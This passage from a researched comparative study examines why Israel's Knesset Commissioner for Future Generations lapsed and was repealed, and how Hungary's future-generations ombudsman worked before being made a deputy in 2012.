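| The title is too grand | Call the officer an adviser | Shoham |
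| A former judge carries too much authority | Appoint a professor of ecology next time | Shoham |
| The staff is too large | Use the research centre's staff | Shoham, Horowitz |
| The office might enter disputes over security | Exclude clear questions of foreign affairs and defence | Students and green groups |
| Members might be unable to work with the commissioner | Allow each new Knesset to replace him | Students and green groups |

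The offer to drop the delay clause was the most generous, because delay was the commissioner's only means of putting real pressure on a government. Levin did not accept it because he objected to the commissioner's opinions, and a commissioner without the power to delay would still have had opinions. He rejected the new title for a similar reason, saying that the old one described the office accurately.

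Levin told the students and green groups that he respected the work they had put into their proposal but thought it "much worse than the existing law". They wanted a public council to work with the commissioner, which they thought would give a wider range of people a say. Levin thought it would mean more unelected people trying to influence Knesset members.

Khenin and Shoham asked for a study day before the committee went any further. Levin promised another committee meeting instead, and the committee sent the bill to its first reading by 4 votes to 1. The Knesset passed the final repeal in December, less than six weeks later. Lapid's original bill had taken 14 months to become law.

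### Should an unelected officer speak for the unborn?

Levin's main objection was that the commissioner would have personal opinions like anyone else, but the public would treat them as impartial, so a Knesset member who disagreed would start at a disadvantage. He said that he could argue with Horowitz as an equal because voters had elected them both, but that he could not argue that way with "the oracle of Delphi". This objection had nothing to do with money or with how Shoham had done the job.

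Levin illustrated this with Bedouin settlement in the Negev desert. If researchers forecast that the settlements would spread over a much larger area if current trends continued, one member might welcome this as a people growing on its own land. Another might look for a balance between housing and open country, and Levin himself might see a threat to the state. All three would accept the forecast but disagree about what kind of country to leave behind, and he saw no reason why an appointed official should have a special say in that.

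The political theorist Ludvig Beckman makes a related, more general argument that the democratic right to take part in making laws belongs to the people those laws bind, not to everyone they affect. On this view, the citizens of 2080 have no claim to a voice in 2010, because their Knesset will be able to repeal whatever the 2010 Knesset passed. If Beckman is right, the democratic argument for a commissioner fails, but the argument from justice remains, because a parliament can owe fair treatment to people who have no right to a vote.

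Although the Knesset of 2080 can change the school curriculum, it can't easily clean a poisoned aquifer or recover the money missing from a pension fund. Dennis Thompson, another political theorist, argues that living citizens should act as trustees for later ones and preserve their ability to govern themselves. A commissioner who followed Thompson would ask whether a decision leaves people in 2080 able to choose, which doesn't require guessing what they will want.

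This partly answers Levin's remark that he did not know who had received the gift of prophecy. Fodor cites an example from the philosopher Ernest Partridge, in which campers have a duty to leave their site clean for whoever comes next. They don't know who will come or when, but they can be confident that the person won't want broken glass. A commissioner can be almost as confident that people in 2080 will want clean water, but has no such basis for saying whether they'll want a railway to Eilat.

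So Levin's objection is strong when the dispute is about values and much weaker when it is about lasting physical damage or hidden debts. The 2001 law did not distinguish between the two. Its list of fields included law and demography, which in Israel is tied to the conflict between Jews and Arabs. Levin asked what law had to do with the commissioner, and Shoham admitted that his office had not dealt with it. A shorter list would have removed some of Levin's best examples.

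Horowitz replied that members could ignore the commissioner's advice. He compared the office to the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister even though there is already a defence ministry. Levin answered that an adviser speaks in private, while a commissioner puts public pressure on the people he advises. That distinction is fair, but the State Comptroller also exerts public pressure, and Levin was not proposing to abolish that office.

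The choice between independence and accountability is harder to avoid. Fodor quotes another writer, Nagy, who thought that future generations need representatives who are not waiting for re-election. Levin distrusted the commissioner for the same reason. Letting each new Knesset replace the commissioner, as the students and green groups suggested, would have made the office more accountable, but it would also have given the commissioner a reason to please the current majority, which would defeat much of the office's purpose.

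Levin also asked why only the Knesset should have such an adviser, and whether the students would support a commissioner to tell judges how their rulings affected future generations. Their director said it could only help. Levin jokingly offered to join the campaign, then admitted he disliked the idea for judges too.

### Other explanations

Shinui, Lapid's party, had won 15 seats in 2003 but split early in 2006 and lost all its seats in that year's election. This left the office without the party that had proposed it, which may partly explain the lapse, but members of Labor, Meretz and Likud still spoke against Itzhaki's rushed repeal. Itzik, an opponent of the office, also said that Avraham Poraz, a leading figure in Shinui who had helped conceive the office, had told her the office was a failure and allowed her to quote him. If she reported him fairly, a larger Shinui might not have fought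 very hard for it.

Resentment over the budget is a more likely cause. Gal-On told the 2006 meeting that some people in the coalition had strongly disliked the commission's interventions in the Arrangements Law. Shoham told the same meeting that his positions had not always suited coalition chairs, especially on the budget. In 2010 he said the attempt to close the office began when the government, prime minister and Speaker changed. He attributed it to cases in which his support for long-term measures had hurt certain interests, but he did not name the cases. Itzhaki, as coalition chair, had to get the government's bills through the Knesset, so he had an obvious motive, but nobody produced evidence that he acted on it.

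Horowitz hinted in 2010 that personal quarrels had also played a part. Itzik denied that her decision was personal, although she talked a lot about Shoham's pay. Dislike of Shoham can't explain much, because he was leaving anyway and in 2006 had invited the committee to choose someone else and pay them less. Neither Itzik nor her successor Rivlin, who returned as Speaker in 2009, appointed a new commissioner.

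In the committee minutes, the 2006 debate is mainly about cost and the 2010 debate is mainly about authority. The post was already vacant by 2010, so repeal could save only what a future commissioner might have cost. Later summaries tend to merge the two episodes. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, for example, cites cost and excessive authority together as the reasons for abolition. It also quotes a Knesset member who complained that the commission had not separated facts from moral judgements, which is close to what Levin said.

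The record therefore supports a different explanation for each event. The office lapsed in 2006 because a Speaker who thought it was not worth its cost controlled every step of the appointment, and her coalition probably had its own reasons to welcome the vacancy. The Knesset repealed the law in 2010 because Levin and Gafni opposed unelected authority in general and the largest opposition party agreed to help them. The four-year vacancy made repeal easier. Michaeli, who knew of the commission's work only from the press, remarked that the bill would abolish something that did not exist in practice.

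### Attempts to bring it back

Miki Haimovich of the centrist Blue and White party introduced bills to revive the office in the Knesset elected in September 2019 and again in the next, elected in March 2020. Israel was going through a series of inconclusive elections, and neither Knesset lasted a year. Levin was Speaker for most of the second Knesset.

Five members of the governing coalition tried again on 6 December 2021 with the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021). They restored several ideas from Lapid's first draft, including a single seven-year term and a note in every bill on its effects on future generations. They also defined future generations as people not yet born, which the 2001 law had failed to do. The new commissioner would have had no right to "reasonable time" to prepare an opinion, and so no power to delay legislation.

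Other parts of the bill would have given Levin more grounds for complaint. It required candidates to be qualified to sit on the Supreme Court, and a retired Supreme Court judge would chair the seven-member panel that screened them. One panel member would come from environmental organisations.

The drafters did not address the cause of the 2006 vacancy. Their bill set no deadline for appointing a new commissioner when a term ended. It provided a substitute only if the commissioner was temporarily unable to work, and for no more than six months. The Speaker would still set up the screening panel, so another Speaker could have left the post empty by not setting one up.

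The government seemed sympathetic to the bill, since Yair Lapid, whose father had proposed the original office, led the coalition's largest party. But the coalition collapsed, and the Knesset dissolved in June 2022 without passing the bill.

Ackerman and Garma suggest placing a new commission under the prime minister instead of in parliament, with power to make ministries carry out its plans. That would spare Knesset members the public criticism that Levin objected to. The commission would also answer to the head of the government whose short-term decisions it was supposed to question.

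## What could Hungary's ombudsman do before 2012?

Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations had nearly six times as many staff as Shoham. Unlike Shoham, he could enter a factory, read its documents and join its neighbours in a lawsuit against it. But his findings were not binding, and the law largely limited him to environmental matters.

### A seven-year campaign

Unlike Israel's office, Hungary's began with a public campaign. An environmental group called Protect the Future (Védegylet) started pressing for an ombudsman in May 2000. László Sólyom, who had been the first president of the Constitutional Court, and another lawyer, Boldizsár Nagy, drafted a bill for the group. *An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021) reports that Sólyom wanted the ombudsman to be independent, have wide powers and act without waiting for complaints.

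Sólyom's court had already ruled in 1994 that the state could not let the environment deteriorate, or even risk its deterioration. It also held that individuals could not simply claim the right to a healthy environment for themselves, as they could most rights. The state had to make up for this with laws and institutions, which could include an ombudsman.

The political parties took little interest at first, so in November 2000 the campaigners and other groups set up an unofficial ombudsman, which followed the rules in the draft bill, took up environmental cases and published a report each year. Two members of parliament, Katalin Szili and Gyula Hegyi, introduced the bill in 2001. It needed a two-thirds majority, and the largest opposition party would not support it. A second attempt in 2006 got through two committees, but parliament's term ended before the final vote.

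Tóth Ambrusné (2010), in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, explains how the campaigners won over all five parties in 2007. She worked for the commissioner as a legal adviser, and her account of the campaign relies on an interview with Benedek Jávor, a former member of Protect the Future. The Alliance of Free Democrats, which wanted a cheap state, objected to another public body, so the other parties agreed to abolish the post of deputy to the general ombudsman. Fidesz, then the main opposition party, liked the idea of an officer with strong powers to investigate state authorities. The governing party backed the bill because two of its members had originally tabled it.

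The parties also had reason to want some agreement. Someone had leaked a speech in which the prime minister talked about hiding the state of the budget before the election, and politics had become very bitter. When the parties reached a deal at a round table, the campaigners immediately called a press conference so that no party could back out quietly. Parliament passed the law almost unanimously in November 2007. It took effect on 1 December, according to the Hungarian Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights' *Annual Report Hungary 2007* (2018).

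Tóth Ambrusné calculates that 85 per cent of the powers in the campaigners' proposal survived. But Fülöp (2010), the first commissioner, wrote in his first report to parliament, *A jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának beszámolója 2008–2009*, that little remained of the original idea except the words "future generations" in the title. The two were probably measuring different things, since parliament kept most of the powers the campaigners had asked for but narrowed the subject they applied to. The commissioner was to protect the right to a healthy environment, and had no general legal duty to look after future people's interests in areas such as pensions or schools.

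### Four nominations

The president nominated each ombudsman, and two thirds of parliament had to agree. Sólyom, who had drafted the first bill, had become president in 2005, so he also chose the candidates. He did not consult the parties, and they gave this as their reason for not supporting his first three nominees. The post therefore stood empty for almost six months after the law took effect.

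In late May 2008 parliament accepted Sólyom's fourth nomination and elected Sándor Fülöp to a six-year term. He was an environmental lawyer and academic who had once been a public prosecutor, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Hungary's Green Ombudsman puts environmental futures at the heart of decision-making* (2010).

The two-thirds rule that had delayed Fülöp's election later protected him, because parliament also needed a two-thirds majority to remove him and could do so only for exceptional reasons. His term was two years longer than parliament's. He had to report to the members every year but could carry on working if they rejected the report. Shoham, by contrast, had depended on the Speaker and one committee.

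### Which powers bound anyone

| Power | What the commissioner could do | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Investigate a citizen's complaint, or a case of his own choosing | No, but the authority had to reply by a deadline |
| Documents and sites | Enter premises and read files without a court's permission | Yes, though a minister once refused him |
| Bills | Comment on government drafts and speak in parliament | Ministries had to consult him but could ignore his advice |
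| Local plans | Comment on a council's development plans | No |
| Damaging activity | Call on a person or company to stop | No, but he could then ask a court to stop it |
| Official permits | Appeal, or seek suspension if a permit looked illegal and threatened irreversible damage | His request did not settle the matter |
| Lawsuits | Join a case about the environment or start one | The court's judgment did |
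| Constitutional review | Ask the Constitutional Court to examine a law | The court's ruling did |

Anyone could complain within a year of the final decision, but normally only after using up every appeal inside the administration and before going to court. A team of lawyers and at least one scientist then investigated. In larger cases they visited the site and talked to residents and officials. They sent a draft to everyone involved and, after considering the replies, Fülöp issued a "statement". In it he could find an "impropriety", meaning a breach of a constitutional right, even if the officials had followed the ordinary law.

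The ombudsman had an unusually strong right to information. Göpel and Pearce (2013), in *Guarding our Future*, a booklet for the World Future Council, rated it the most generous among the commissioners they compared. But the government did not always comply with it. In 2008 Hungary sold some of its spare rights to emit greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, and promised the buyers that it would spend the money on additional cuts in emissions. The government used the proceeds to make the budget look healthier, and later assigned 14.5 billion forints to a housing renovation programme that was going ahead anyway. Fülöp repeatedly asked the minister in charge of the prime minister's office for documents about this. The minister broke the law by withholding them, and Fülöp had to publish his findings without them in November 2009.

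Accounts differ on the commissioner's power to stop damaging activity. Göpel and Pearce write that he could order a person or company to stop, as an exceptional measure. Tóth Ambrusné, who cites the articles of the law, describes a weaker power. In her account, the commissioner could call on a polluter to stop and set a deadline for an answer, then ask a court to suspend the activity if the answer was unsatisfactory. Her version is more convincing because it is more detailed and comes from inside the office, which had no obvious reason to play down its own powers.

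Joining a lawsuit could have much larger consequences than issuing a statement. In a village near a metal and waste-processing works, residents endured heavy brown smoke and a stench. Fülöp joined a civil case on their side, and the court of first instance banned the works from operating. The judgment was not yet final, and the workers demonstrated for fear of losing their jobs. Many other complainants asked him to join their cases, but he usually refused because parliament had meant this power for exceptional use. By the end of 2009 he had joined four cases, and by July 2010 he had started one himself.

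### Outside the legislative process

Nothing suggests that Hungary copied Israel, although the two offices had similar titles. Protect the Future launched its campaign ten months before the Knesset passed its law, and Sólyom based his draft on Hungary's 1993 ombudsman act. Both officers could demand information and comment on bills, but Shoham did so from inside parliament, while Fülöp worked outside the legislative process and spent much of his time on citizens' complaints.

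Fülöp had less influence over law-making than Shoham. Shoham received every bill automatically, whereas Fülöp depended on ministries to send him their drafts. Some sent them late or not at all, so his staff had to look for news of them through informal contacts and parliamentary committees' agendas. He also lacked Shoham's power to delay bills.

The agriculture ministry did not send the ombudsman its forestry bill, which he thought would weaken forest protection. He learned of it and took his objections to parliament's environment committee, whose members used them to draft amendments. The final law contained several additional safeguards. He was less successful with a bill that would exempt some users of hot groundwater from pumping it back underground. The same committee supported him unanimously and President Sólyom vetoed the bill, but parliament passed it again.

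The law also entitled the commissioner to help form Hungary's position in European Union negotiations. This could have been one of his most valuable rights, because EU law determined 80 to 90 per cent of Hungary's environmental rules. But the government never gave him the papers he needed to use the right.

Fülöp had a narrower subject than Shoham but better tools for handling individual cases. He tried to widen it by arguing that the state budget, railway timetables and farm subsidies all affected the environment. This was reasonable, but it let his opponents challenge his authority. When people complained about a plan to reorganise four regional water companies, he asked the state holding company to wait until he had finished his investigation. The company replied with a long legal argument that the matter was outside his jurisdiction. Fülöp answered that the safety of drinking water depended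 on how the companies were run. He had not finished the case when he reported to parliament in February 2010.

### The radar station above Pécs

The defence ministry wanted to build a military radar station on Tubes, a hill above Pécs, a city of about 160,000 people. The city council and several local groups feared its radiation would harm people's health, and they challenged the building permit in court. The case began before Fülöp's office existed, and he later joined it on the claimants' side at their request.

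His staff found a different problem, a threat to the city's drinking water. The site lay in the protected zone around one of the water sources, in limestone through which pollution can travel quickly. The builders planned to use explosives, the station would store substances that could contaminate the water, and nobody had a workable plan for its sewage. This was a better argument for an ombudsman for future generations to make. Fülöp said that nobody knew the long-term effects of the radiation, whereas the threat to the water was easier to show and might be very hard to reverse.

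The Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled against the city. It held that special rules for military buildings, which allowed exceptions to the ordinary building rules, also took precedence over the protection of water sources. Fülöp then asked the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review, and it annulled the permit. The defence minister announced that the ministry would not build the station on Tubes, though in principle it could have applied for a new permit.

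Fülöp told the journalists Johnson and Asquith in 2010 that his office had supported the claimants with four long written arguments. It is hard to say how much these contributed. The city and the local groups had been fighting for some time, the ministry had once dropped the project on its own, and the council had closed the road up the hill. But Fülöp's staff had made water a central issue, and the local groups said his support had helped them professionally and morally.

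At Szerencs, near the Tokaj wine region, a company planned to burn straw in a 50-megawatt power station next to a world heritage site. By Fülöp's account, the plant would have needed 200 return lorry trips a day, with fuel coming from as far as 80 kilometres away. He found that no authority had assessed the effects on the site. The authority that had approved the plant rejected his recommendations, and he lost in court. He took the case to the Supreme Court, and while it was pending, the investor's backers seemed to lose interest because of the long dispute. The culture ministry also began to draft a law on world heritage sites, which Hungary had lacked for more than 20 years, and asked Fülöp's staff to help.

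### Staff, money and caseload

The office was fully staffed by the end of 2008, with 35 people, including 19 lawyers, two economists, two biologists, an engineer, a doctor and a climate change specialist. Fülöp's report names 31 staff members at the end of 2009, and CONVERGE, a research project that later described the office, put the number at about 40.

Tóth Ambrusné gives the office's funding as 266.8 million forints in 2009 and 259.2 million in 2010. According to Fülöp's accounts, the office spent 291 million in 2009, more than nine tenths of it on pay and related contributions. This does not include general running costs and investment, which came from the budget of the Országgyűlési Biztos Hivatala, the office that all the ombudsmen shared.

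By the end of 2009 Commissioner Fülöp had received 422 complaints, or about 30 a month since the office became fully operational. His staff had opened 271 investigations and finished 97, leaving 174 unfinished. Tóth Ambrusné blamed the backlog on the office having to train people and work out procedures while complaints were already arriving. In the same period the government sent Fülöp 119 proposals, and he took part in 81 consultations on legislation.

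Many of the complaints were about local building plans and noise. Fülöp thought building plans particularly important because they determined which green areas would survive, and permits followed from them almost automatically. He told a committee of the Hungarian Parliament in 2012 that building plans had again been his largest group of cases in 2011. One council in Budapest wanted to allow denser housing near a motorway, where noise and air pollution were already close to or above the legal limits. After Fülöp objected, the council postponed the plan and ordered an assessment of its effects.

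The noise complaints had much less to do with future generations. A man in the village of Heréd objected to noise from a playground opposite his house, and Fülöp's staff found that officials had mishandled his complaint. An ombudsman has to take such cases seriously, but each one took time that the staff could have spent on larger, slower dangers. Complaints also tend to arrive late. When a reservoir of toxic red sludge burst in western Hungary in October 2010, Fülöp's staff went to the site, but he said their real work would begin after the authorities had acted.

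To avoid spending all his time on complaints, Fülöp started three research projects meant to last his whole term. They dealt with environmental information, climate and energy, and villages trying to live sustainably. For the climate and energy project, his staff calculated how much greenhouse gas Hungary could emit between 2000 and 2049. He then asked the political parties to include an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050 in their election programmes.

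### Who rejected the findings

Fülöp wrote in his Hungarian report that in most of the cases where he had found an impropriety, the authorities disagreed with him and would not change what they were doing. A few months later, the Hungarian Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010) gave foreign readers a higher estimate, that authorities had accepted his arguments in roughly half of the cases. Some may have changed their minds in between. The two versions also give different counts of the cases where he had found an impropriety, 61 in the Hungarian and 26 in the English, perhaps because the higher figure includes drafts. Because the numbers are uncertain, the safest conclusion is that authorities rejected his findings at least about as often as they accepted them.

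Opposition grew with the amount of money involved. Tóth Ambrusné writes that when Fülöp investigated a large investment, the developer or the council usually first disputed his right to do so. The council at Páty, near Budapest, had approved a golf course, a hotel and up to 1,600 homes. Fülöp found that the project intruded on land between settlements that was legally required to stay open. The council rejected his statement, and he prepared to go to the Constitutional Court.

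Other authorities resisted Fülöp at first but later cooperated in part. In January 2009 the mayor of Budapest declared a smog alert but said that drivers who broke the traffic ban would face no penalty. Fülöp listed the penalties he thought the law already allowed. The mayor disagreed with this reading, but he asked for a change in the law to make the penalties clear. When smog threatened the city again the next winter, he asked Fülöp's office for legal advice.

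Fülöp had almost no influence on the national budget, where future generations perhaps had most at stake. He criticised the 2010 budget for cutting money for railways and environmental protection, wrote to the prime minister and held a conference on the subject, but the budget did not change. Tóth Ambrusné counts his campaign for the country's gene banks, which preserve old varieties of crops, among his successes. But by Fülöp's own figures, the draft budget halved the banks' funding from 600 million forints to 300 million, so the success was limited at best.

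He got on much better with parliament's environment committee, where government and opposition members supported him in nearly every case. That support helped him less when a bill reached the full chamber, as had happened with the hot-water bill. CONVERGE concluded that the office had only limited influence on legislation, though the office had existed for less than four years.

In 2011 Fülöp criticised parliament, which was free to ignore him, over its resolution on expanding the Paks nuclear power station. The campaign group Energiaklub had asked him to examine how members reached the decision. According to Energiaklub's *Decision on Paks expansion unfounded* (2011), he found that they had relied on a page and a half of explanation without any concrete facts. Nobody had assessed the likely effects or established whether Hungary needed the extra electricity.

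## Why did Hungary turn the ombudsman into a deputy in 2012?

Fülöp lost his independence because a government with a two-thirds majority wrote a new constitution with one ombudsman instead of four. Ministers said a single office would be more consistent and cheaper to run. One of Fülöp's former colleagues thought the real reason was that his office had got in the authorities' way. But there is little evidence that the government singled Fülöp out, since the same reform demoted another ombudsman on identical terms and removed a third altogether.

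### Five seats to spare

In April 2010 Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP), won 263 of parliament's 386 seats, or 68 per cent. Changing the constitution took 258 votes. To block a change, defenders of the ombudsman would have needed every opposition member and at least six government members on their side. In 2007, by contrast, neither large party could have created the office without the other, so they had to bargain.

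The office also lost its most powerful supporter in August 2010, when László Sólyom, who had drafted the first ombudsman bill and nominated Fülöp, left the presidency. Parliament chose a Fidesz politician, Pál Schmitt, to succeed him.

Hungary's parliament, the Országgyűlés, adopted the Fundamental Law on 18 April 2011, according to Krajnyák's *Hungary*, a chapter on how the constitution protects the environment. The bill already provided for a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights with deputies. On 25 March, Gábor Ivády, an independent member, had tried to keep three separate commissioners, including one for future generations. His amendment (Országgyűlés, *Módosító javaslat*) would have let each act independently and required a cardinal act, which needs a two-thirds vote, for any change to the detailed rules.

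Ivády pointed out that the bill's sponsors counted responsibility for future generations among the constitution's greatest merits but were giving those generations' representative a subordinate role. He argued that the interests of future generations often clash with economic ones, and that a deputy would defend them less effectively than an independent commissioner. Parliament kept the single commissioner despite his objections.

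### Act CXI

Three months later parliament filled in the details with the Hungarian Parliament's *Act CXI of 2011 on the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (2011).

| Ombudsman until the end of 2011 | From 1 January 2012 |
|---|---|
| Civil rights (Máté Szabó) | Becomes Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and keeps his six-year term |
| Future generations (Sándor Fülöp) | Becomes a deputy to Szabó |
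| National and ethnic minorities (Ernő Kállai) | Becomes a deputy to Szabó |
| Data protection | Loses his post; a new authority under a different head takes over |

Parliament had elected Fülöp in May 2008 for six years, so he should have been an independent ombudsman until May 2014. Act CXI made him a deputy and set his mandate to end with Szabó's, in September 2013. This shortened his term by about eight months and took away his independence for the remaining 20. Because the majority changed the post itself rather than dismissing him, it did not have to show the exceptional reasons that removal would have required.

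Section 11 of the Act makes the commissioner independent and forbids anyone to give him instructions. One proposed amendment, which the Hungarian Parliament published with the bill's papers, would have given the deputies the same guarantee, but the Act does not include it.

Opposition members made several other attempts to strengthen the deputy, which are recorded in a committee report of 8 July 2011, the Országgyűlés' *Ajánlás az alapvető jogok biztosáról szóló T/3585. számú törvényjavaslat záró vitájához* (2011). András Schiffer, of the green party LMP, wanted the deputy to be able to call on polluters to stop, take them to court and approach the Constitutional Court himself. The constitutional affairs committee ruled this out of order because parliament had already decided on the same text. Mónika Lamperth, a Socialist, proposed that each deputy should have at least 15 per cent of the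 office's civil servants, and never fewer than 20 people. Fewer than a third of the committee supported her. Schiffer also proposed that the commissioner should need the deputies' consent to the internal rules governing them, but fewer than a third supported that either.

The report also notes that only two sections of the bill needed a two-thirds vote. Both were among the provisions that amended or repealed older laws. The majority therefore used its two-thirds vote to dismantle the old system, but most of the new Act was ordinary law.

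### The case for a single ombudsman

The government's consultation draft, Magyar Kormány's *2011. évi … törvény az alapvető jogok biztosáról* (2011), gave the aim as effective, uniform and complete protection of fundamental rights. Merging the offices also had some precedent. As Debisso and Szabó point out, the general ombudsman had been responsible for the right to a healthy environment before Hungary created a separate post for it. (The second of these authors is Marcel Szabó, who later succeeded Fülöp, and not Máté Szabó.)

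The fullest public defence of the merger came on 22 November 2011, when parliament's sustainable development committee questioned Máté Szabó and Krisztián Gáva, a deputy state secretary at the justice ministry. The committee's chair was Benedek Jávor, by then an LMP member of parliament, who had helped run the campaign for the office. The Országgyűlés' *Jegyzőkönyv* (2011), the minutes of the meeting, shows that some of the government's complaints about the old system had substance.

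The four ombudsmen shared about 200 staff and a common administration, but Szabó said they had never agreed on working rules for it, which the State Audit Office had criticised. One unit of 17 people had its own international department of four. The other ombudsmen's offices had also built up de facto international departments, while the shared one had little to do. Consultants found that some heads forbade their staff to talk to colleagues in the other offices. The ombudsmen had listened to the same firm's report on the organisation two years earlier but had changed nothing.

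Parliament could have corrected most of these faults without demoting anyone. Four independent ombudsmen can share one international department and one personnel office without any of them answering to another.

The argument for consistency is stronger. During a smog alert in Budapest, for example, a ban on private cars protects people's health but restricts drivers' use of their property. One ombudsman might support the ban and another oppose it, leaving the city with conflicting recommendations. A single commissioner would have to weigh both rights before making a recommendation. Gáva told the committee that a single organisation with a single legal practice would protect rights better.

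But the compromise then happens inside the office, where the public cannot see what the deputy wanted. Zlinszky, who had worked in Fülöp's office, discussed the smog alert in an interview with Fodor and compared specialised ombudsmen to ministries, which a government keeps separate partly because some conflicts between interests should be argued in the open. The better arrangement probably depends on how often the commissioner would privately decide against the interests of future generations. If he usually sided with his deputy, the merger would do little harm.

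Szabó's answers to the committee gave some reason to worry. He held up a picture of a many-coloured crystal as his model for the new organisation and said that green was one of its colours but not the most important. He wanted a central staff able to defend every right, without separate groups of environmental or minority specialists. Jávor objected that Szabó could not treat future generations and minorities as two subjects among many, because the constitution had singled them out for special attention.

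The financial case was weak. Gáva described the merger as a saving, but Szabó said the draft budget for 2012 was roughly what the separate offices had received in total before. It also made no allowance for new duties, even though citizens were losing their general right to ask the Constitutional Court to review a law and many would now have to go through the commissioner. Szabó did not know whether to expect 5 such requests or 5,000.

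### A reluctant beneficiary

Szabó gained more from the reform than anyone else in the old system, since he kept his full term and took over two colleagues' powers. He also seems to have preferred a single ombudsman in principle. When he mentioned countries where one person holds the post for decades, he added that there was naturally only one, and asked why there should be more. But in July he had told the news site Origo that the deputies would have a decisive role and needed a proper staff, and Jávor reminded him of this.

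By November he sounded much less confident. He called the year's law-making a rush job and expected parliament to have to correct it. Fülöp and Kállai would keep their full powers and budgets until 31 December and become his deputies the next day, with no transition period. He said nobody could instantly turn three commissioners into a chief and two deputies, and compared the task to having to move into a fully renovated flat on 1 January without being allowed to send in the builders beforehand.

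A week before the meeting, Szabó had also learned that Attila Péterfalvi, the official who had planned the whole reorganisation, was leaving to head the new data-protection authority. Szabó told members to expect a temporary loss of efficiency and staff turnover of 15 to 20 per cent.

Jávor asked what would prevent environmental protection from getting worse, and how the new office would comply with the Constitutional Court's 1994 ruling against weakening it. Szabó replied that nobody could measure such a thing from year to year, and called the idea laughable. Jávor said at the end that he was still worried.

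### What the campaign obtained

The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises European governments, reviewed the new constitution in its *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011). The Commission left Hungary to choose between one ombudsman and several, but said that the change should not lower the existing level of protection. Hungarian officials attended the plenary meeting that discussed and adopted the opinion on 17 June, according to the Commission's notice *Hungary* (2011). The opinion had little effect in Hungary, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee complained in August that there had been no meaningful debate on it there, in *The case of the Hungarian Government with the Venice Commission* (2011).

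In the same month as the Venice meeting, the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development wrote to József Szájer, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament who had led the drafting of the constitution. Its appeal, *Save the world's only Commissioner for Future Generations* (2011), urged Hungary to keep its global lead. Eighteen members of the Alliance for Future Generations signed the letter.

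The campaign failed to keep the office independent, but the final law was somewhat better than a simple merger. Gáva told the committee that compromises had added several powers to protect future generations. At least one probably came from within Fidesz. A party member's amendment, the Országgyűlés' *Kapcsolódó módosító javaslat* (2011), proposed that the commissioner comment on long-term development plans and other plans affecting the quality of life of future generations. The Act contains almost the same words, though it gives this power to the commissioner rather than the deputy.

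It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed to this. Andor Nagy, a KDNP member and the committee's deputy chair, said that he had personally worked to get the environment and future generations into the constitution, and had gone as far as he could. Foreign letters may have helped him, but as a sympathetic member of a governing party, he could also have achieved this alone.

Nagy thought Jávor was raising the alarm too early. He said Fülöp's staying on as deputy was a personal guarantee, and asked the committee to wait six months or a year before judging the system.

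The guarantee lasted eight months. On 2 January 2012, the first Monday under the new law, Szabó dismissed 14 of Fülöp's immediate colleagues. Two days later, five environmental groups, including Greenpeace Hungary, protested in a statement, *Erős zöld ombudsmant!* (Magyar Madártani és Természetvédelmi Egyesület, 2012). They wrote that Szabó had told the staff by email at nine in the morning, without giving proper reasons, to leave for good by four that afternoon. They considered one of those dismissed to be among the best environmental lawyers in the country, and they demanded that Szabó reverse the decision.

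Act CXI let each deputy appoint and dismiss his staff, but it let Szabó decide how many there would be. Gáva had told the committee that two staff members would satisfy the law. Lamperth's minimum of 20 would have prevented such large cuts.

Fülöp's resignation took effect on 1 September 2012. The *Report on the Activities of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary* (2013) gives the year as 2011 in its introduction, which must be a misprint, because he did not become a deputy until 2012. On 8 October, Parliament elected Marcel Szabó to replace him. Szabó was an academic expert on international environmental law who had advised Fülöp's staff, but he had also represented the government at the International Court of Justice and held a post in the ministry that prepared Act CXI.

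### Was Fülöp the target?

Zlinszky told Fodor in 2013 that the ombudsman had been "a thorn in the side of the authority". He accepted that a country might close such an office because it worked badly, but did not think this was the reason in Hungary. He said nobody had ever shown that the office was wrong about anything. That is an exaggeration, since Fülöp had lost in court over the Szerencs power station. Zlinszky was also defending his own work, though he might still be right about the motive.

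The other explanation is that the government was reducing the number of independent bodies in general, and would have merged the office whatever Fülöp had done. The two explanations overlap, because a government that dislikes scrutiny will dislike any ombudsman who is good at the job. But if the government was retaliating, Fülöp should have fared worse than ombudsmen who had caused less trouble, and the decision to merge his office should have followed a clash with him. Letters or minutes in which ministers complained about his findings would be stronger evidence of retaliation. If the government was reducing independent bodies in general, it should have treated the specialised ombudsmen alike and made similar changes elsewhere in the state.

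The Act treated Fülöp no worse than Kállai, and it treated the data-protection commissioner worse than either. A single subsection made both Fülöp and Kállai deputies, with the same conditions on their mandates, even though Kállai's work on minorities had nothing to do with power stations or radar.

The timing does not suggest retaliation either. Fülöp's best-known disputes, including those over the radar station, the Szerencs plant and the money from emission rights, began under the previous, Socialist-led government. Fidesz was then in opposition and had backed an ombudsman with strong powers to investigate the state. Once in government, it had more reason to object to those powers, but it had just as much reason to object to the other ombudsmen's. The bill that made him a deputy was before parliament by March 2011, less than a year after Fidesz took office, so nothing he did later that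 year can explain the bill.

No sequence of events connects Fülöp's demotion to any of his findings as clearly as one connects the removal of András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, to his criticism of the government. Baka publicly criticised the government's plans for the courts, most prominently in a speech to parliament in November 2011. Within weeks, members of the governing parties proposed ending his term, and he lost his post three and a half years early. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights relied largely on this sequence when it found that his criticism had led to his removal.

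The Baka case also fits the wider pattern. In the same period the government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced many senior judges out at once, and ended most citizens' right to ask the Constitutional Court for a general review of laws. The environmental groups wrote that it had also cut the staff and budgets of environmental authorities and most of the funding for green organisations. Those cuts could support either explanation, because the government may have had little patience with environmental objections in particular, even if it had no quarrel with Fülöp.

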